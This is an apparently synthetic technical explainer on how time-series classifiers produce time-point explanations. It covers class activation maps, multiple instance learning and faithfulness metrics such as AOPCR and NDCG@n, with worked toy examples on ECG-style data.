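# How time-series classifiers can explain their own decisions: built-in time-point scores, class activation maps and SHAP

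## Time-series classifiers and scores for single time points

A time series is an ordered list of measurements, such as an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's voltage every few milliseconds. A time-series classifier assigns one label to the whole series, such as "normal" or "abnormal" for an ECG. A doctor who sees only the label has little to check it against, so researchers have built classifiers that also score each measurement by how much it counted for or against the label. Some neural networks compute these scores as part of making a prediction, while others need a separate procedure to estimate them afterwards.

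ECG200, a small public data set, is a simple example of the task. According to RDocumentation's *ecg200* entry, it holds 200 heartbeats, of which 133 are normal and 67 are from cases of myocardial infarction (heart attack). Each heartbeat is a series of 96 measurements, or time points, so its length is T = 96. Clinical collections are much larger. *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset* (Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues, 2020) describes 21,837 recordings from 18,885 patients. Each recording lasts ten seconds and covers twelve leads, or channels, with 5,000 time points per lead at the full rate of 500 measurements a second. The labels come from a list of 71 standard statements and apply to the whole recording; 9,528 recordings have the statement "normal ECG".

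### From the series to the label

A series is $X = (x_1, \dots, x_T)$, and a classifier is a function that maps $X$ to one probability per class. In *Deep learning for time series classification*, Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2018) trained 8,730 neural networks on 97 time-series data sets. Their best design, a deep convolutional network, was about as accurate as HIVE-COTE, a combination of 37 classifiers that was then the most accurate method. Convolutional networks have remained a standard choice since, and most of them share the same basic structure.

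Most of the network is the encoder, a stack of convolutional layers. A convolution slides a short filter along the series and, at every position, multiplies the filter's values by the measurements beneath them and adds up the products. For example, a filter of three values, each equal to one third, computes a moving average. Training sets the filter values so that they help separate the classes. Each layer applies many filters to the output of the previous layer. Some of these networks keep the series at its full length, so the encoder produces a list of d numbers for each time point, called its embedding $z_t$. In the networks in *Inherently Interpretable Time Series Classification via Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Cheung and colleagues, 2023), d is 128. Because each filter covers several time points, the embedding of a time point also depends on the measurements around it.

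The last part, the pooling head, turns T embeddings into one prediction. The traditional head uses global average pooling (GAP): it averages the embeddings over time and hands the result to a linear classifier, which holds a weight vector $w_c$ and a constant $b_c$ for each class c. The output is a class score, also called a logit:

$$S_c = w_c \cdot \left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_t\right) + b_c$$

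A final function, softmax, turns the class scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

Averaging over time makes a class score hard to explain. A score of 1.0 may come from one large deflection or from a weak tendency along the whole heartbeat, and the two cases look alike after averaging. The network collapses the time axis before it classifies, so it makes no prediction for any single time point (Rehman and Mondal, 2026, *SEA-Net*). If the classifier is instead applied to every embedding before averaging, each time point gets its own score for each class. With a linear classifier, both orders give the same class scores, which is why class activation maps (CAM) can recover time-point values from ordinary global average pooling (GAP) networks.

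### Reading the scores

Suppose a network classifies a series of four time points as either A ("abnormal") or B ("normal"). The network has scored each time point for each class.

| | Time point 1 | Time point 2 | Time point 3 | Time point 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A (abnormal) | 0 | 4 | 1 | −1 | 1.0 |
| Class B (normal) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The averages are the class scores. Softmax turns 1.0 and 0.5 into probabilities of about 62% and 38%, and the model picks A.

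The row for class A is also the explanation for the model's answer. Each time point adds a quarter of its score to the class score, so time point 1 contributes 0, time point 2 contributes 1.0, time point 3 contributes 0.25 and time point 4 contributes −0.25. These contributions add up to exactly the class score of 1.0. Time point 2 is therefore the main reason the model answered "abnormal", while time point 4 counted against that answer.

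A high score for A is not necessarily a reason to prefer A to B, because softmax depends only on the differences between class scores. Subtracting the second row from the first gives −1, 4, 0 and −1 for the four time points, which average to A's lead over B of 0.5. Time point 3 supports A and B equally, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. Time point 1 looked neutral, but it works against A because it supports B. The explanation for one class is therefore incomplete without the rows for the other classes.

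A time-point score is the signed amount by which one time point supports or opposes one class. Many explanation methods provide less information. The saliency scores in *ShapeX* (2025), for instance, run from 0 to 1 and express how important each measurement is for the predicted label, so their sign cannot distinguish evidence for the label from evidence against it. Attention weights, which some networks use to compute a weighted average of embeddings, give each time point a single number for all classes together. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) illustrates the problem this can cause with two heat maps of a photograph of a dog. One map presents the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other the evidence for a transverse flute, but the maps look essentially the same.

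Even a signed score for the right class shows only where the curve mattered, not whether its height, its slope or a missing bump was the reason. *L2GTX* (2026) criticises most explanation methods for time series on this point and proposes to describe trends and peaks instead. De Felice, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability in Deep Time Series Models Demands Semantic Alignment* that clinicians may struggle to reason in terms of "timestep 47" but can relate to the onset of tachycardia, a racing heartbeat. The objection is fair, because a doctor given only time-point scores still needs someone to look at the curve around time point 47 and recognise what is there. The scores do narrow the search, which helps more in a series of 5,000 time points than in one of 96.

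### Learning time-point scores without time-point labels

A network can only learn from the labels it gets, and almost no data set labels single time points. According to Early and colleagues, marking the informative stretches of an ECG takes a medical practitioner a great deal of time, and anyone applying a method that needs such labels to new data would have to repeat the work. The sizes of the public ECG collections support this. For *LUDB*, Kalyakulina, Yusipov and colleagues (2018) had cardiologists mark the boundaries of every wave by hand in 200 recordings, less than a hundredth of the number in PTB-XL. Scharpf, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Decoder Design Matters for ECG Delineation*, still call such annotations scarce and time-consuming to obtain, and used PTB-XL only as unlabelled data.

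An explanation would need labels for the time points that make a recording abnormal, but wave boundaries only mark where each wave begins and ends. For some diagnoses, no clear set of time points makes the recording abnormal. PTB-XL contains 826 recordings with sinus tachycardia, in which the beats follow each other too quickly. The evidence is the spacing of the beats, so a cardiologist asked to mark the abnormal time points could reasonably mark all of them or none.

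Multiple instance learning (MIL) is the branch of machine learning that deals with items that come in sets, called bags, where only the bag has a label (Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues, *Multiple Instance Learning*, 2016). *A Unified Approach to Count-Based Weakly-Supervised Learning* (2023) repeats an example from drug research, where chemists can observe the effect of a group of conformations, the shapes that a molecule can take, without seeing which shape is responsible. For a time series, the bag is the whole series and the items are its time points. The network has to predict the bag's label, and *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (Ilse, 2018) describes finding the key items that trigger that label as a further challenge.

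In its oldest form, MIL assumes that a bag is positive if and only if at least one item in it is positive. This assumption suits a long recording with one abnormal beat, but it suits tachycardia poorly and has no natural place for evidence against a class. Early and colleagues drop it and assume only that the order of the time points matters. In the toy example, the head averages over all four time points, including the one with a negative score.

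It may seem odd that training on bag labels should produce sensible scores for single time points at all. The arithmetic of one training step makes it stranger still. The usual training loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class. When the head takes a plain average, the derivative of this loss with respect to the score of time point t for class c is

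$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{t,c}} = \frac{p_c - y_c}{T}$$

where $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The time point t does not appear on the right-hand side. If the toy series really is abnormal, the derivative for class A is (0.62 − 1)/4, or about −0.09, at all four time points. Training calls for a higher "abnormal" score everywhere, with no preference for the time point that deserves it.

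Time points get different scores because the model learns one set of weights from all the series and uses it to score every time point. A flat stretch between beats occurs in both normal and abnormal recordings, so training on abnormal recordings raises its "abnormal" score and training on normal ones lowers it. If a deformed wave occurs only in abnormal recordings, training only raises its score. Over many series, the patterns that distinguish the classes come to have high scores. Any pattern that happens to accompany the label will also get a high score, even if it has nothing to do with the heart.

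### Built-in and post-hoc explanations

The scores in the toy example are a built-in explanation because they consist of quantities that the model itself uses to compute its prediction. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure run on the finished model. SHAP, a widely used family of post-hoc methods, estimates the effect of each input by running the model on many altered versions of the series. This distinction is common in current work; *CoLaX* (2026), for example, refers to intrinsic transparency and post-hoc approaches. According to *AnchorMoE* (2026), the weakness of post-hoc explanations is that they are produced separately from the computation behind the prediction, so someone must check externally whether the two agree.

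Rudin made the best-known case for building explanations into the model itself. She argues that a post-hoc explanation cannot match an opaque model everywhere, because if it did, it would equal the model and the original would be unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%. An interpretable model instead provides its own explanation, which is faithful to what it computes.

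How much of this applies to neural networks with time-point scores is less clear than their designers sometimes suggest. One of Rudin's examples is a list of three rules, about age and past crimes, that predicts whether someone will be arrested again. A reader can follow every step of that list, but only the last step of a network with time-point scores. Anyone can check that 0, 4, 1 and −1 average to 1.0, but the 4 comes from an encoder that may have hundreds of thousands of weights, and the table doesn't show how the encoder produced it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, respond to Rudin that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs verifying, and that such models should face the same tests as post-hoc methods. Their example is attention, which many researchers considered inherently interpretable until experiments cast doubt on it.

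### Faithfulness and localisation

Those tests can measure two different properties, which are easily confused because they go by similar names. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model relied on, and localisation is how well it finds the time points known to define the class. A model can rely on other time points, so a faithful explanation can score poorly on localisation.

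Suppose that in the toy series a cardiologist recognises the sign of a heart attack at time point 3, while time point 2 is a burst of electrical noise from a loose electrode. In the training data such noise was more frequent among the sick patients, perhaps because one ward had poor equipment, and the network learned to treat it as evidence of disease. (Such noise is common enough that PTB-XL has separate entries for burst noise and electrode problems.) The scores 0, 4, 1, −1 then describe the pooling head's calculation exactly, but the highest one falls on the noise. A heat map that highlighted time point 3 would mark the sign of the heart attack but misrepresent how the model reached its decision. A doctor might well prefer the heat map but would be worse off with it, because only the scores show that the diagnosis rests on noise from a loose electrode.

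For this reason Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human-provided labels in tests of faithfulness. An explanation method has to work on the model's mistakes as well as its successes. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by the researcher Camburu that makes the same distinction between describing a model's decision and giving the true reasons for the correct answer. Faithfulness is also harder to measure than localisation. To test localisation, researchers can plant a pattern in synthetic data and use NDCG@n, a ranking measure, to compare the explanation with the planted positions. Faithfulness can't be checked against a known answer in this way because the model's decision process is not directly observable, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes, so researchers rely on indirect measures. The usual one in work on time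 series is AOPCR, which measures how far the class score falls when the time points that the explanation ranks highest are removed.

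## How explanations of time series are tested

AOPCR is short for "area over the perturbation curve, compared with random". To compute it for one series and one class, an experimenter ranks the time points by their scores for that class, deletes them from the series in that order and runs the model again after every deletion. If the ranking is good, the class score should drop early. Let $X_{-j}$ be the series without its j highest-ranked time points, and O the ranking. The average fall is

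$$\mathrm{AOPC}(X, O) = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left[S_c(X) - S_c(X_{-j})\right]$$

A class score can also fall simply because much of the series is missing. Early and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with three random rankings $R_1$, $R_2$ and $R_3$ and subtract the result:

$$\mathrm{AOPCR} = \mathrm{AOPC}(X, O) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{r=1}^{3}\mathrm{AOPC}(X, R_r)$$

A ranking no better than chance gets an AOPCR of about 0, and a negative value means that random deletion lowered the class score more than deletion in the ranked order did. AOPCR has no upper limit because class scores have no fixed scale, and Rehman and Mondal found that longer training alone can raise it.

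For a series of 1,008 time points, the full calculation takes 1,007 runs of the model per ranking. Early and colleagues shorten it to ten runs by deleting 5% of the series at a time and stopping at half. The shorter version is somewhat less precise, because the order of the roughly 50 time points deleted together has no effect on the result. It also never deletes the bottom half of the ranking, where most of the evidence against the class usually sits. *TimeSliver* (Pandey, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2026) tests this evidence separately by masking the 2% or 5% of time points that count most strongly against the predicted class and checking whether the score for that class rises.

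### Deleting measurements or embeddings

It matters a great deal whether the experimenter deletes measurements from the raw series or embeddings from the encoder's output. In their formula for MILLET, a family of classifiers with built-in time-point scores, Early and colleagues delete measurements. They call the model again after each deletion, so the encoder processes the shortened series from the start. Each remaining time point keeps its original positional encoding, a set of numbers that MILLET adds to an embedding to mark its place in the series. If the first 20 time points are deleted, the 21st is still encoded as the 21st.

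Deleting embeddings instead would give any model that averages its time-point scores the best possible result for its own explanation, however badly the encoder had mixed up the evidence. In the toy series, the time-point scores for "abnormal" were 0, 4, 1 and −1, which average 1.0. Removing the embedding of time point 2 lowers the average to 0. Removing time point 3 as well lowers it to −0.5, and removing time point 1 leaves only −1. The falls from the original average are 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, so AOPC is 1.5. Random deletion leaves the average at 1.0 in the long run, so AOPCR is also 1.5. No other ranking can beat this, because removing the largest number always lowers the average the most.

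Deleting measurements is a harder test. Removing time point 2 from the raw series makes time points 1 and 3 adjacent, so the encoder's filters process a different curve. All the remaining scores can change, and the class score may even rise.

Deleting time points and closing the gaps may produce a series unlike anything in the training data. The two stretches on either side of a gap often meet at a jump, and the class score may fall because of that jump. Subtracting the result for random deletion only partly corrects for this, because random deletion leaves many small gaps. Deleting the points that a good explanation marks as important usually removes one or two long stretches instead.

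Many researchers keep the series at its full length and overwrite the time points, which requires choosing a replacement value. Rehman and Mondal use the mean of the series and overwrite up to 10% of the time points in steps of 1%. Their formula for AOPCR has no random term, although one figure caption describes a comparison with a random order. Their AOPCR is therefore a different measure from MILLET's.

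Zero is the most common replacement value for deleted time points. Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2026), in *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction*, object that a series of zeros is unrealistic. They had to choose a replacement value when computing explanations, because some post-hoc methods also overwrite time points. They averaged the series in each class, then averaged the results over the classes. This worked better than zeros, though it is only one possible choice. An explanation method that overwrites time points with zeros has an advantage in a deletion test that does the same, because the method and the test then measure nearly the same thing.

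### Planted positions

If researchers generate the data themselves, they know which time points define the class. WebTraffic, the data set that Early and colleagues built for this purpose, imitates a week of visits to a website with one value every ten minutes, which gives 1,008 time points. The generator draws a daily wave with peaks in the evening, adds noise and multiplies the result by a weekly wave with more traffic at weekends. The starting level, the size of the waves and the amount of noise differ from series to series. A tenth of the series stay as they are and form the normal class. The others get one of nine signatures:

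| Class | What the generator does |
|---|---|
| Spikes | Adds or subtracts a spike at single time points, each chosen with a probability of 1% |
| Flip | Reverses a window in time |
| Skew | Shifts the midpoint of a window, stretching one side and compressing the other |
| Noise | Adds random noise to a window |
| Cutoff | Replaces a window with values close to zero |
| Average | Smooths a window with a moving average |
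| Wander | Adds or subtracts a straight trend over a window |
| Peak | Puts a smooth bump into a window |
| Trough | Puts a smooth dip into a window |

Each signature except the spikes fills one randomly placed window of 36 to 288 time points (a quarter of a day to two days). The training and test sets each contain 500 series, 50 per class.

To score an explanation against the planted positions, Early and colleagues use NDCG@n, short for "normalised discounted cumulative gain". Here n is the number of planted time points in the series, and $r_j$ is 1 if the time point at rank j is one of them and 0 if not:

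$$\mathrm{NDCG@}n = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j / \log_2(j+1)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} 1 / \log_2(j+1)}$$

The logarithm gives the top ranks more weight, and the denominator is the value for a perfect ranking. Suppose a series has two planted time points and the explanation ranks them first and third. With n = 2, only the first two ranks count. Rank 1 adds 1/log₂2 = 1, and rank 2 adds nothing because it isn't a planted point. A perfect ranking would get 1 + 1/log₂3 = 1.631, so NDCG@2 is 1/1.631 = 0.613. If the explanation had ranked the planted points second and third, NDCG@2 would be 0.631/1.631 = 0.387.

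NDCG@n ignores everything below rank n, so the result of 0.613 would be the same if the second planted time point came last. The area under the precision-recall curve uses the whole ranking. Precision is the share of the selected time points that are planted, and recall is the share of the planted time points that are selected. Adding time points to the selection one at a time, from the highest score down, gives a curve of precision against recall. A standard approximation of the area under it is the average of the precision at the rank of each planted time point. For planted time points at ranks 1 and 3, this is (1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83. In a series of four time points, moving the second planted one to the last rank lowers the average to (1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75.

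Chance levels differ between data sets. With this measure, a random explanation scored 0.35 on one of the synthetic data sets that Pandey and colleagues used and 0.08 on another. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, therefore rescale the area by the planted share of the series, P/T, where P is the number of planted time points:

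$$\mathrm{AUC\text{-}PR}' = \frac{\mathrm{AUC\text{-}PR} - P/T}{1 - P/T}$$

This sets chance to 0 and a perfect ranking to 1. NDCG@n has no such correction, and a random ranking scores n/T on average. In WebTraffic that is about 0.04 for the shortest windows and 0.29 for the longest, so an NDCG@n of 0.3 would be poor for a two-day window but respectable for a six-hour one. NDCG@n is undefined for the 50 normal test series because n is zero.

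A low score does not show whether the model or the explanation is at fault. The model may have relied on something else, like the noise from the loose electrode, or needed only part of the signature. On Cutoff series, the most accurate model that Early and colleagues trained mainly highlighted the start and end of the window. That is a sensible way to spot a cut, but NDCG@n counts the middle of the window as missed. Early and colleagues note that such sparse explanations tend to do worse on NDCG@n but well on AOPCR, because deleting a few points is enough to lower the class score.

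### Retraining on the top-ranked time points

A third way to test an explanation is to keep only the time points it ranks highest and train a new model on them. The new model sees masked series throughout its training, so they are no longer unfamiliar to it, which removes the main objection to deletion. Pandey and colleagues keep the top u% of the time points in each series, set the rest to zero in both the training and the test data, and record the accuracy e(u) of the retrained model. They repeat this for increasing values of u and take the area under the resulting curve:

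$$I(U) = \int_0^U e(u)\,du$$

I(100) covers the whole curve, and I(20) covers only the 20% of time points that the explanation ranks highest. Because the result also depends on how well a network handles zeros, the test retrains four different architectures and averages their accuracies.

Keeping random time points is a strong baseline in this experiment. On FordA, a two-class data set for detecting machine faults, it gave an I(100) of 73.9 out of 100, which is the average accuracy of the retrained models over all levels of masking. Neighbouring measurements resemble each other, so a random sample preserves much of the curve. The ranking of the methods changed with the data. Integrated Gradients, a post-hoc method that adds up the model's gradients between a reference series and the real one, scored 93.7 on FordA. On recordings of animal sounds it scored 63.7, below the 67.9 for random time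 points.

Retraining mostly shows where the data carry information about the class, not whether the original model used that information. In the electrode example, a faithful explanation ranks the noise first. An unfaithful one that ranks the true sign of a heart attack first could score better on this test, because a new model may well learn more from that sign.

The masks can also reveal the class to a retrained model. Pandey and colleagues rank the time points for the class that the original model predicted, so which time points survive depends on that prediction. If explanations tend to favour the start of the series for one class and the end for another, the retrained model can recognise the class from the positions of the zeros. On their EEG data, accuracy fell sharply when the retrained models got the complete series. Pandey and colleagues interpret this as evidence that some time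 points count against the correct class, but masks that reveal the class would produce the same fall.

Serramazza and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the same time points in every series. They train a fast classifier, Hydra, compute explanations for a sample of the training series and combine them into one importance value per time point. They then discard the least important time points and train slower classifiers on the rest. On real data they discarded 80–90% of the input, in some data sets by dropping whole channels, and kept an accuracy comparable to that of models trained on everything. Their aim was to save memory and time, and the method is useful for that. It is a limited test of the explanations, because the retrained classifiers are not the one that the explanations describe. A fixed selection also suits only data whose class patterns always occur in the same place, and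 WebTraffic places its windows at random.

### Evaluation studies and the effect of the class

Deletion tests came to time series from image recognition. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, credit Schlegel and colleagues with the first such test on time series. They also cite a later comparison by Mercier and colleagues, in which no explanation method was best on every measure. Two other benchmarks became common reference points. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, by Aya Abdelsalam Ismail and colleagues (2020), proposed Temporal Saliency Rescaling, which improves time-point explanations for series with several channels. Turbé and colleagues (2023) also altered series during training, so that altered inputs were not new to the model in the deletion test. Pandey and colleagues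 cite their work for the finding that post-hoc explanations are sensitive to parameter settings and often vary greatly between data sets.

These studies mostly reported one average per data set. Baer and colleagues looked at each predicted class separately, using four of the larger data sets in the UCR archive, the standard public collection for time-series classification, and two common convolutional networks, ResNet and InceptionTime. Their measure was the degradation score, which compares deletion from the top of the ranking with deletion from the bottom:

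$$\mathrm{DS} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(p_c^{\text{bottom},i} - p_c^{\text{top},i}\right)$$

Here $p_c^{\text{top},i}$ is the probability of the predicted class after overwriting the i highest-ranked time points, and $p_c^{\text{bottom},i}$ is the same for the i lowest-ranked ones. Because the score uses probabilities, it lies between −1 and 1.

The same explanation method often did well for one class and poorly for another. The replacement values that worked best on average tended to show the largest gaps between classes. Baer and colleagues suspect that the classifiers associate certain replacement values with certain classes. In WebTraffic, for example, Cutoff series contain a stretch of values close to zero, so overwriting a block of raw values with zeros creates the pattern that marks that class. The class score of a Cutoff series might then hardly change, even if the explanation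 were perfect. Such associations could also explain an older result that Baer and colleagues cite. Schlegel and colleagues tried 16 ways of altering series, and on most data sets none of them changed the predicted label of more than 60% of the series.

Baer and colleagues subtract a penalty from an explanation method's average score when its scores differ between classes. With two classes, the penalty is half the difference between the class averages. If a method scores 1 for one class and 0 for the other, the plain average of 0.5 looks moderately good, but the penalty is also 0.5, so the adjusted score is 0.

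In the follow-up study, Baer and colleagues used synthetic data to test whether such gaps come from the deletion test or from the explanations. They generated series of 150 time points, each with one pattern planted at a random place in random noise. The pattern was a raised level, a pulse, a sine wave or a rising trend. In four of the eight data sets, the two classes differed only in the height of the pattern, and in the other four only in its length (30 or 60 time points). Both networks did well on these tasks, with one exception. The researchers then scored three explanation methods by deletion and by AUC-PR′.

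Both tests showed differences between the classes. In seven of the eight data sets, the explanations located the pattern better for the class with the higher or longer pattern. Baer and colleagues conclude that explanation methods perform differently from class to class. But the two tests often disagreed about which class had the better explanations, and their results were weakly correlated.

The low scores of the other class may have a simpler cause. A network that must distinguish a pattern of 30 time points from one of 60 can learn to detect the long pattern and predict "short" otherwise. The evidence for "short" is then the ordinary noise where the pattern would have continued, outside the planted window. An explanation that highlighted this noise would be faithful, but AUC-PR′ would penalize it.

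## Class activation maps on convolutional classifiers

A class activation map (CAM) gives every time point a value for each class, using only the features and weights that an ordinary convolutional classifier already has. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced the method for photographs in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. They replaced the last layers of well-known image networks with global average pooling (GAP) and a single linear layer, which usually lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points. Adding up the last convolutional feature maps, weighted by the linear layer's weights for one class, then gave a heat map of the picture for that class. Boxes drawn around objects from these maps had a top-5 error of 37.1%, although the network had never seen a box in training. This was close to the 34.2% of AlexNet, an older network that was trained on boxes.

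A year later, Wang, Yan and Oates (2016) applied the method to time series in *Time Series Classification from Scratch with Deep Neural Networks*. Their fully convolutional network (FCN) has three convolutional layers, whose filters cover 8, 5 and 3 positions, followed by GAP and a softmax layer. It never skips positions or pools between layers, so a series of T time points yields T embeddings, each with 128 features. The FCN had the lowest error, including ties, on 18 of 44 UCR data sets, more than any of the ten other methods compared. The maps also looked sensible. On CBF, a synthetic data set with three classes, they highlighted a sharp drop for one class, a sharp rise followed by a gradual fall for another, and a long plateau for the third.

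### Splitting the class score

In the formula for the class score of a GAP network, the weights can move inside the average, because the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products:

$$S_c = w_c \cdot \left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_t\right) + b_c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_c \cdot z_t + b_c$$

The class activation map consists of the T values $M_c(t) = w_c \cdot z_t$. The class score is therefore exactly the time average of the map plus a constant, the bias $b_c$.

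Suppose the encoder produces three features for each of the four time points in the toy series, the weights are (2, −1, 0) for class A and (0, 0, 1) for class B, and both biases are zero.

| | Time point 1 | Time point 2 | Time point 3 | Time point 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Feature 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Feature 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Map for A | 0 | 4 | 1 | −1 | 1.0 |
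| Map for B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

A GAP network uses only the last column. For A, it computes 2 × 0.75 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.0. The class activation map applies the same weights to each time point's column, so time point 2 gets 2 × 2 = 4. The two bottom rows are the time-point scores from the original toy example.

Published versions of the formula differ slightly. Zhou and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both write the class score as a sum over positions instead of an average, which makes the score T times larger but leaves the map values unchanged. Zhou and colleagues also set the bias to zero because it hardly affected accuracy. Leaving out a network's bias shifts every value in a class's map by the same amount, which keeps the ranking of time points but can change their signs. For example, if A had a bias of 2, time point 4 would have −1 on the map and +1 with the bias included. *CAPE*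 (2024), a later variant for images, adds the bias back for this reason.

The split works for class scores but not for probabilities. Applying softmax at each time point gives class A probabilities of about 27%, 98%, 50% and 27%, which average 50.5%, but the model's probability for A is 62%. A map value is part of the class score and can't be read as a share of the probability.

### Averaging before or after classifying

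Now suppose a network applies its linear layer to every embedding first and averages afterwards. Each time point gets a score $s_{t,c} = w_c \cdot z_t + b_c$, and the average of these scores is the same $S_c$ as before. With equal weights, the two networks therefore have equal class scores, losses and gradients for every series. If they start training from the same weights, they stay the same apart from rounding errors.

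Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2018) proved this equivalence for images in *Adversarial Complementary Learning for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*. They needed the maps while the network was running, because their method erases the regions that one classifier highlights and trains a second classifier on the rest. They found that the two orders gave very similar maps, and attributed the small differences to randomness in training. Early and colleagues call the version that classifies first "Instance pooling". By their count, an FCN has about 265,600 parameters with either head, since only the order of two steps changes.

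The equivalence between averaging before and after classification depends on the classifier being linear. A classifier that replaces negative numbers with zero is not linear. If two time points have the values 4 and −4, averaging first gives 0, and the classifier returns 0. Classifying first gives 4 and 0, whose average is 2.

In a GAP network with a linear classifier, the class score is already the average of the time-point scores $w_c \cdot z_t$ plus the bias, and the network's weights and embeddings completely determine those scores. This makes the usual account of how GAP affects explanations hard to accept. Rehman and Mondal write that with GAP "no per-time-point prediction exists", and Early and colleagues likewise say that GAP does not inherently produce time-point predictions. Both are right about the steps the program carries out, since it never computes the individual scores on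 its way to the label.

Early and colleagues class CAM as a lightweight post-hoc method because its values are not part of the model's output. This is a fair description of when the values appear, but the usual objection to post-hoc explanations, that they may disagree with the model, does not apply, at least to the calculation after the encoder. It also follows that any difference between CAM and Instance pooling in MILLET's results must come from something other than the order of the two steps, such as the positional encodings, the padding or the randomness of training.

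CAM needs very little computation. Stacking the embeddings gives a matrix of T rows and d columns, and multiplying it by the matrix of class weights produces the maps for all classes at once. On WebTraffic, with 1,008 time points, 128 features and 10 classes, this takes about 1.3 million multiplications. Rehman and Mondal report that running MILLET once with an InceptionTime encoder on such a series takes 848 million operations, so the maps add well under 1%. The network does not have to run again if the program keeps the embeddings.

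### Maps of hand movements and meat samples

In their 2018 review, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues drew maps for two networks, the FCN and ResNet, a deeper network with shortcut connections between its layers. Their first example was GunPoint, a data set that tracks the horizontal position of an actor's right hand. In one class, the actor draws a replica gun from a hip holster, aims it for a second and puts it back. In the other, they make the same movement but point a finger.

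Both networks classified almost every series correctly, and their maps largely agreed. The maps highlighted the parts where the hand moved quickly and gave almost no weight to the flat stretches. They highlighted the raising of the arm, and some also highlighted the moment when the actor lowers it. Ye and Keogh had earlier identified that moment with shapelets, short pieces of a curve that distinguish the classes. GunPoint has no labels for single time points, so this comparison is about the best check available, and it relies on judging coloured curves by eye.

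ResNet reached 97% accuracy and the FCN 83% on Meat, a collection of infrared spectra from chicken, pork and turkey in which the "time points" are positions along the spectrum. For both pork and turkey, the FCN's map highlighted a bump near the end of the curve that the two meats share. ResNet's map gave the bump almost no weight. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues concluded that ResNet is more accurate because it filters out regions that do not distinguish the classes.

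This is plausible, but the maps don't establish it. If chicken lacks the bump, a network can correctly treat the bump as evidence for both pork and turkey, because it helps to rule out chicken even though it doesn't help to tell the other two apart. A high value on the pork map is compatible with both readings, because the map shows only what raised the score for pork, not how the same position affected the scores for the other classes.

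### The same curve on every map

Softmax depends only on differences between class scores, so the maps can change while the predicted probabilities stay the same. In the toy network, adding the vector (−2, 0, 2) to the weights of both classes changes the weights for A to (0, −1, 2) and those for B to (−2, 0, 3).

| | Time point 1 | Time point 2 | Time point 3 | Time point 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
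| Added to both maps | 2 | −4 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| New map for A | 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| New map for B | 3 | −4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A minus B | −1 | 4 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |

Both class scores fall by 0.5, so the probability of A is still 62%. The change adds equal amounts to both scores for any other series too, so the old and new networks always make identical predictions. Yet the old map for A peaks at time point 2, while the new one peaks at time point 1 and is zero at time point 2.

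The bottom row, A's lead over B at each time point, is the same for both networks.

Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, prove the general rule for image classifiers. Adding any one map to the maps of all classes leaves the probabilities unchanged, whereas the difference maps are unique and determine the probabilities. In the notation for time series, with the bias included in each score,

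$$p_c = \frac{1}{\sum_{k} \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(s_{t,c} - s_{t,k}\right)\right)}$$

With two classes, the formula is the sigmoid of the difference between their scores (*DiffGradCAM*, 2025). For the toy series, this gives $1/(1 + e^{-0.5})$, or 62%.

Setpal and Liu encountered the problem while training networks to ignore the background of photographs. Penalizing background values in a single-class map may have little effect, because the network can shift the map without changing its predictions. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) had already made a similar argument about gradients and concluded that a single class score is meaningless on its own.

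The training loss does not determine which curve the maps share, because it depends only on the probabilities, which are the same for every choice. Under plain gradient descent, the weight updates sum to zero across classes because the terms $p_c - y_c$ do. The average weight vector therefore keeps its random initial value, and every single-class map contains a leftover from initialisation. Adam, the optimiser that Wang and colleagues used for the FCN, scales each weight's update separately, so the average can drift. A penalty on large weights would shrink the average towards zero.

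How much this distorts maps in practice is less certain. Zhou and colleagues' maps located objects well without any correction, so the shared curve can't have dominated them. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods* leaves open why gradients look so orderly when they could take almost any form. The ambiguity complicates the deletion tests, because AOPCR measures drops in the class score. The two toy networks could get different AOPCR values for class A despite making the same predictions.

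There are several ways to remove the ambiguity:

- **Difference maps.** Setpal and Liu subtract one class's map from another's. This uses only the model's own numbers, but a data set with ten classes needs nine difference maps to explain one prediction.
- **Subtracting the average map of all classes.** This gives a single map per class but can hide evidence. If a time point scores 2 for A, 4 for B and 0 for C, A minus the average is 0, although the time point favours B over A and A over C.
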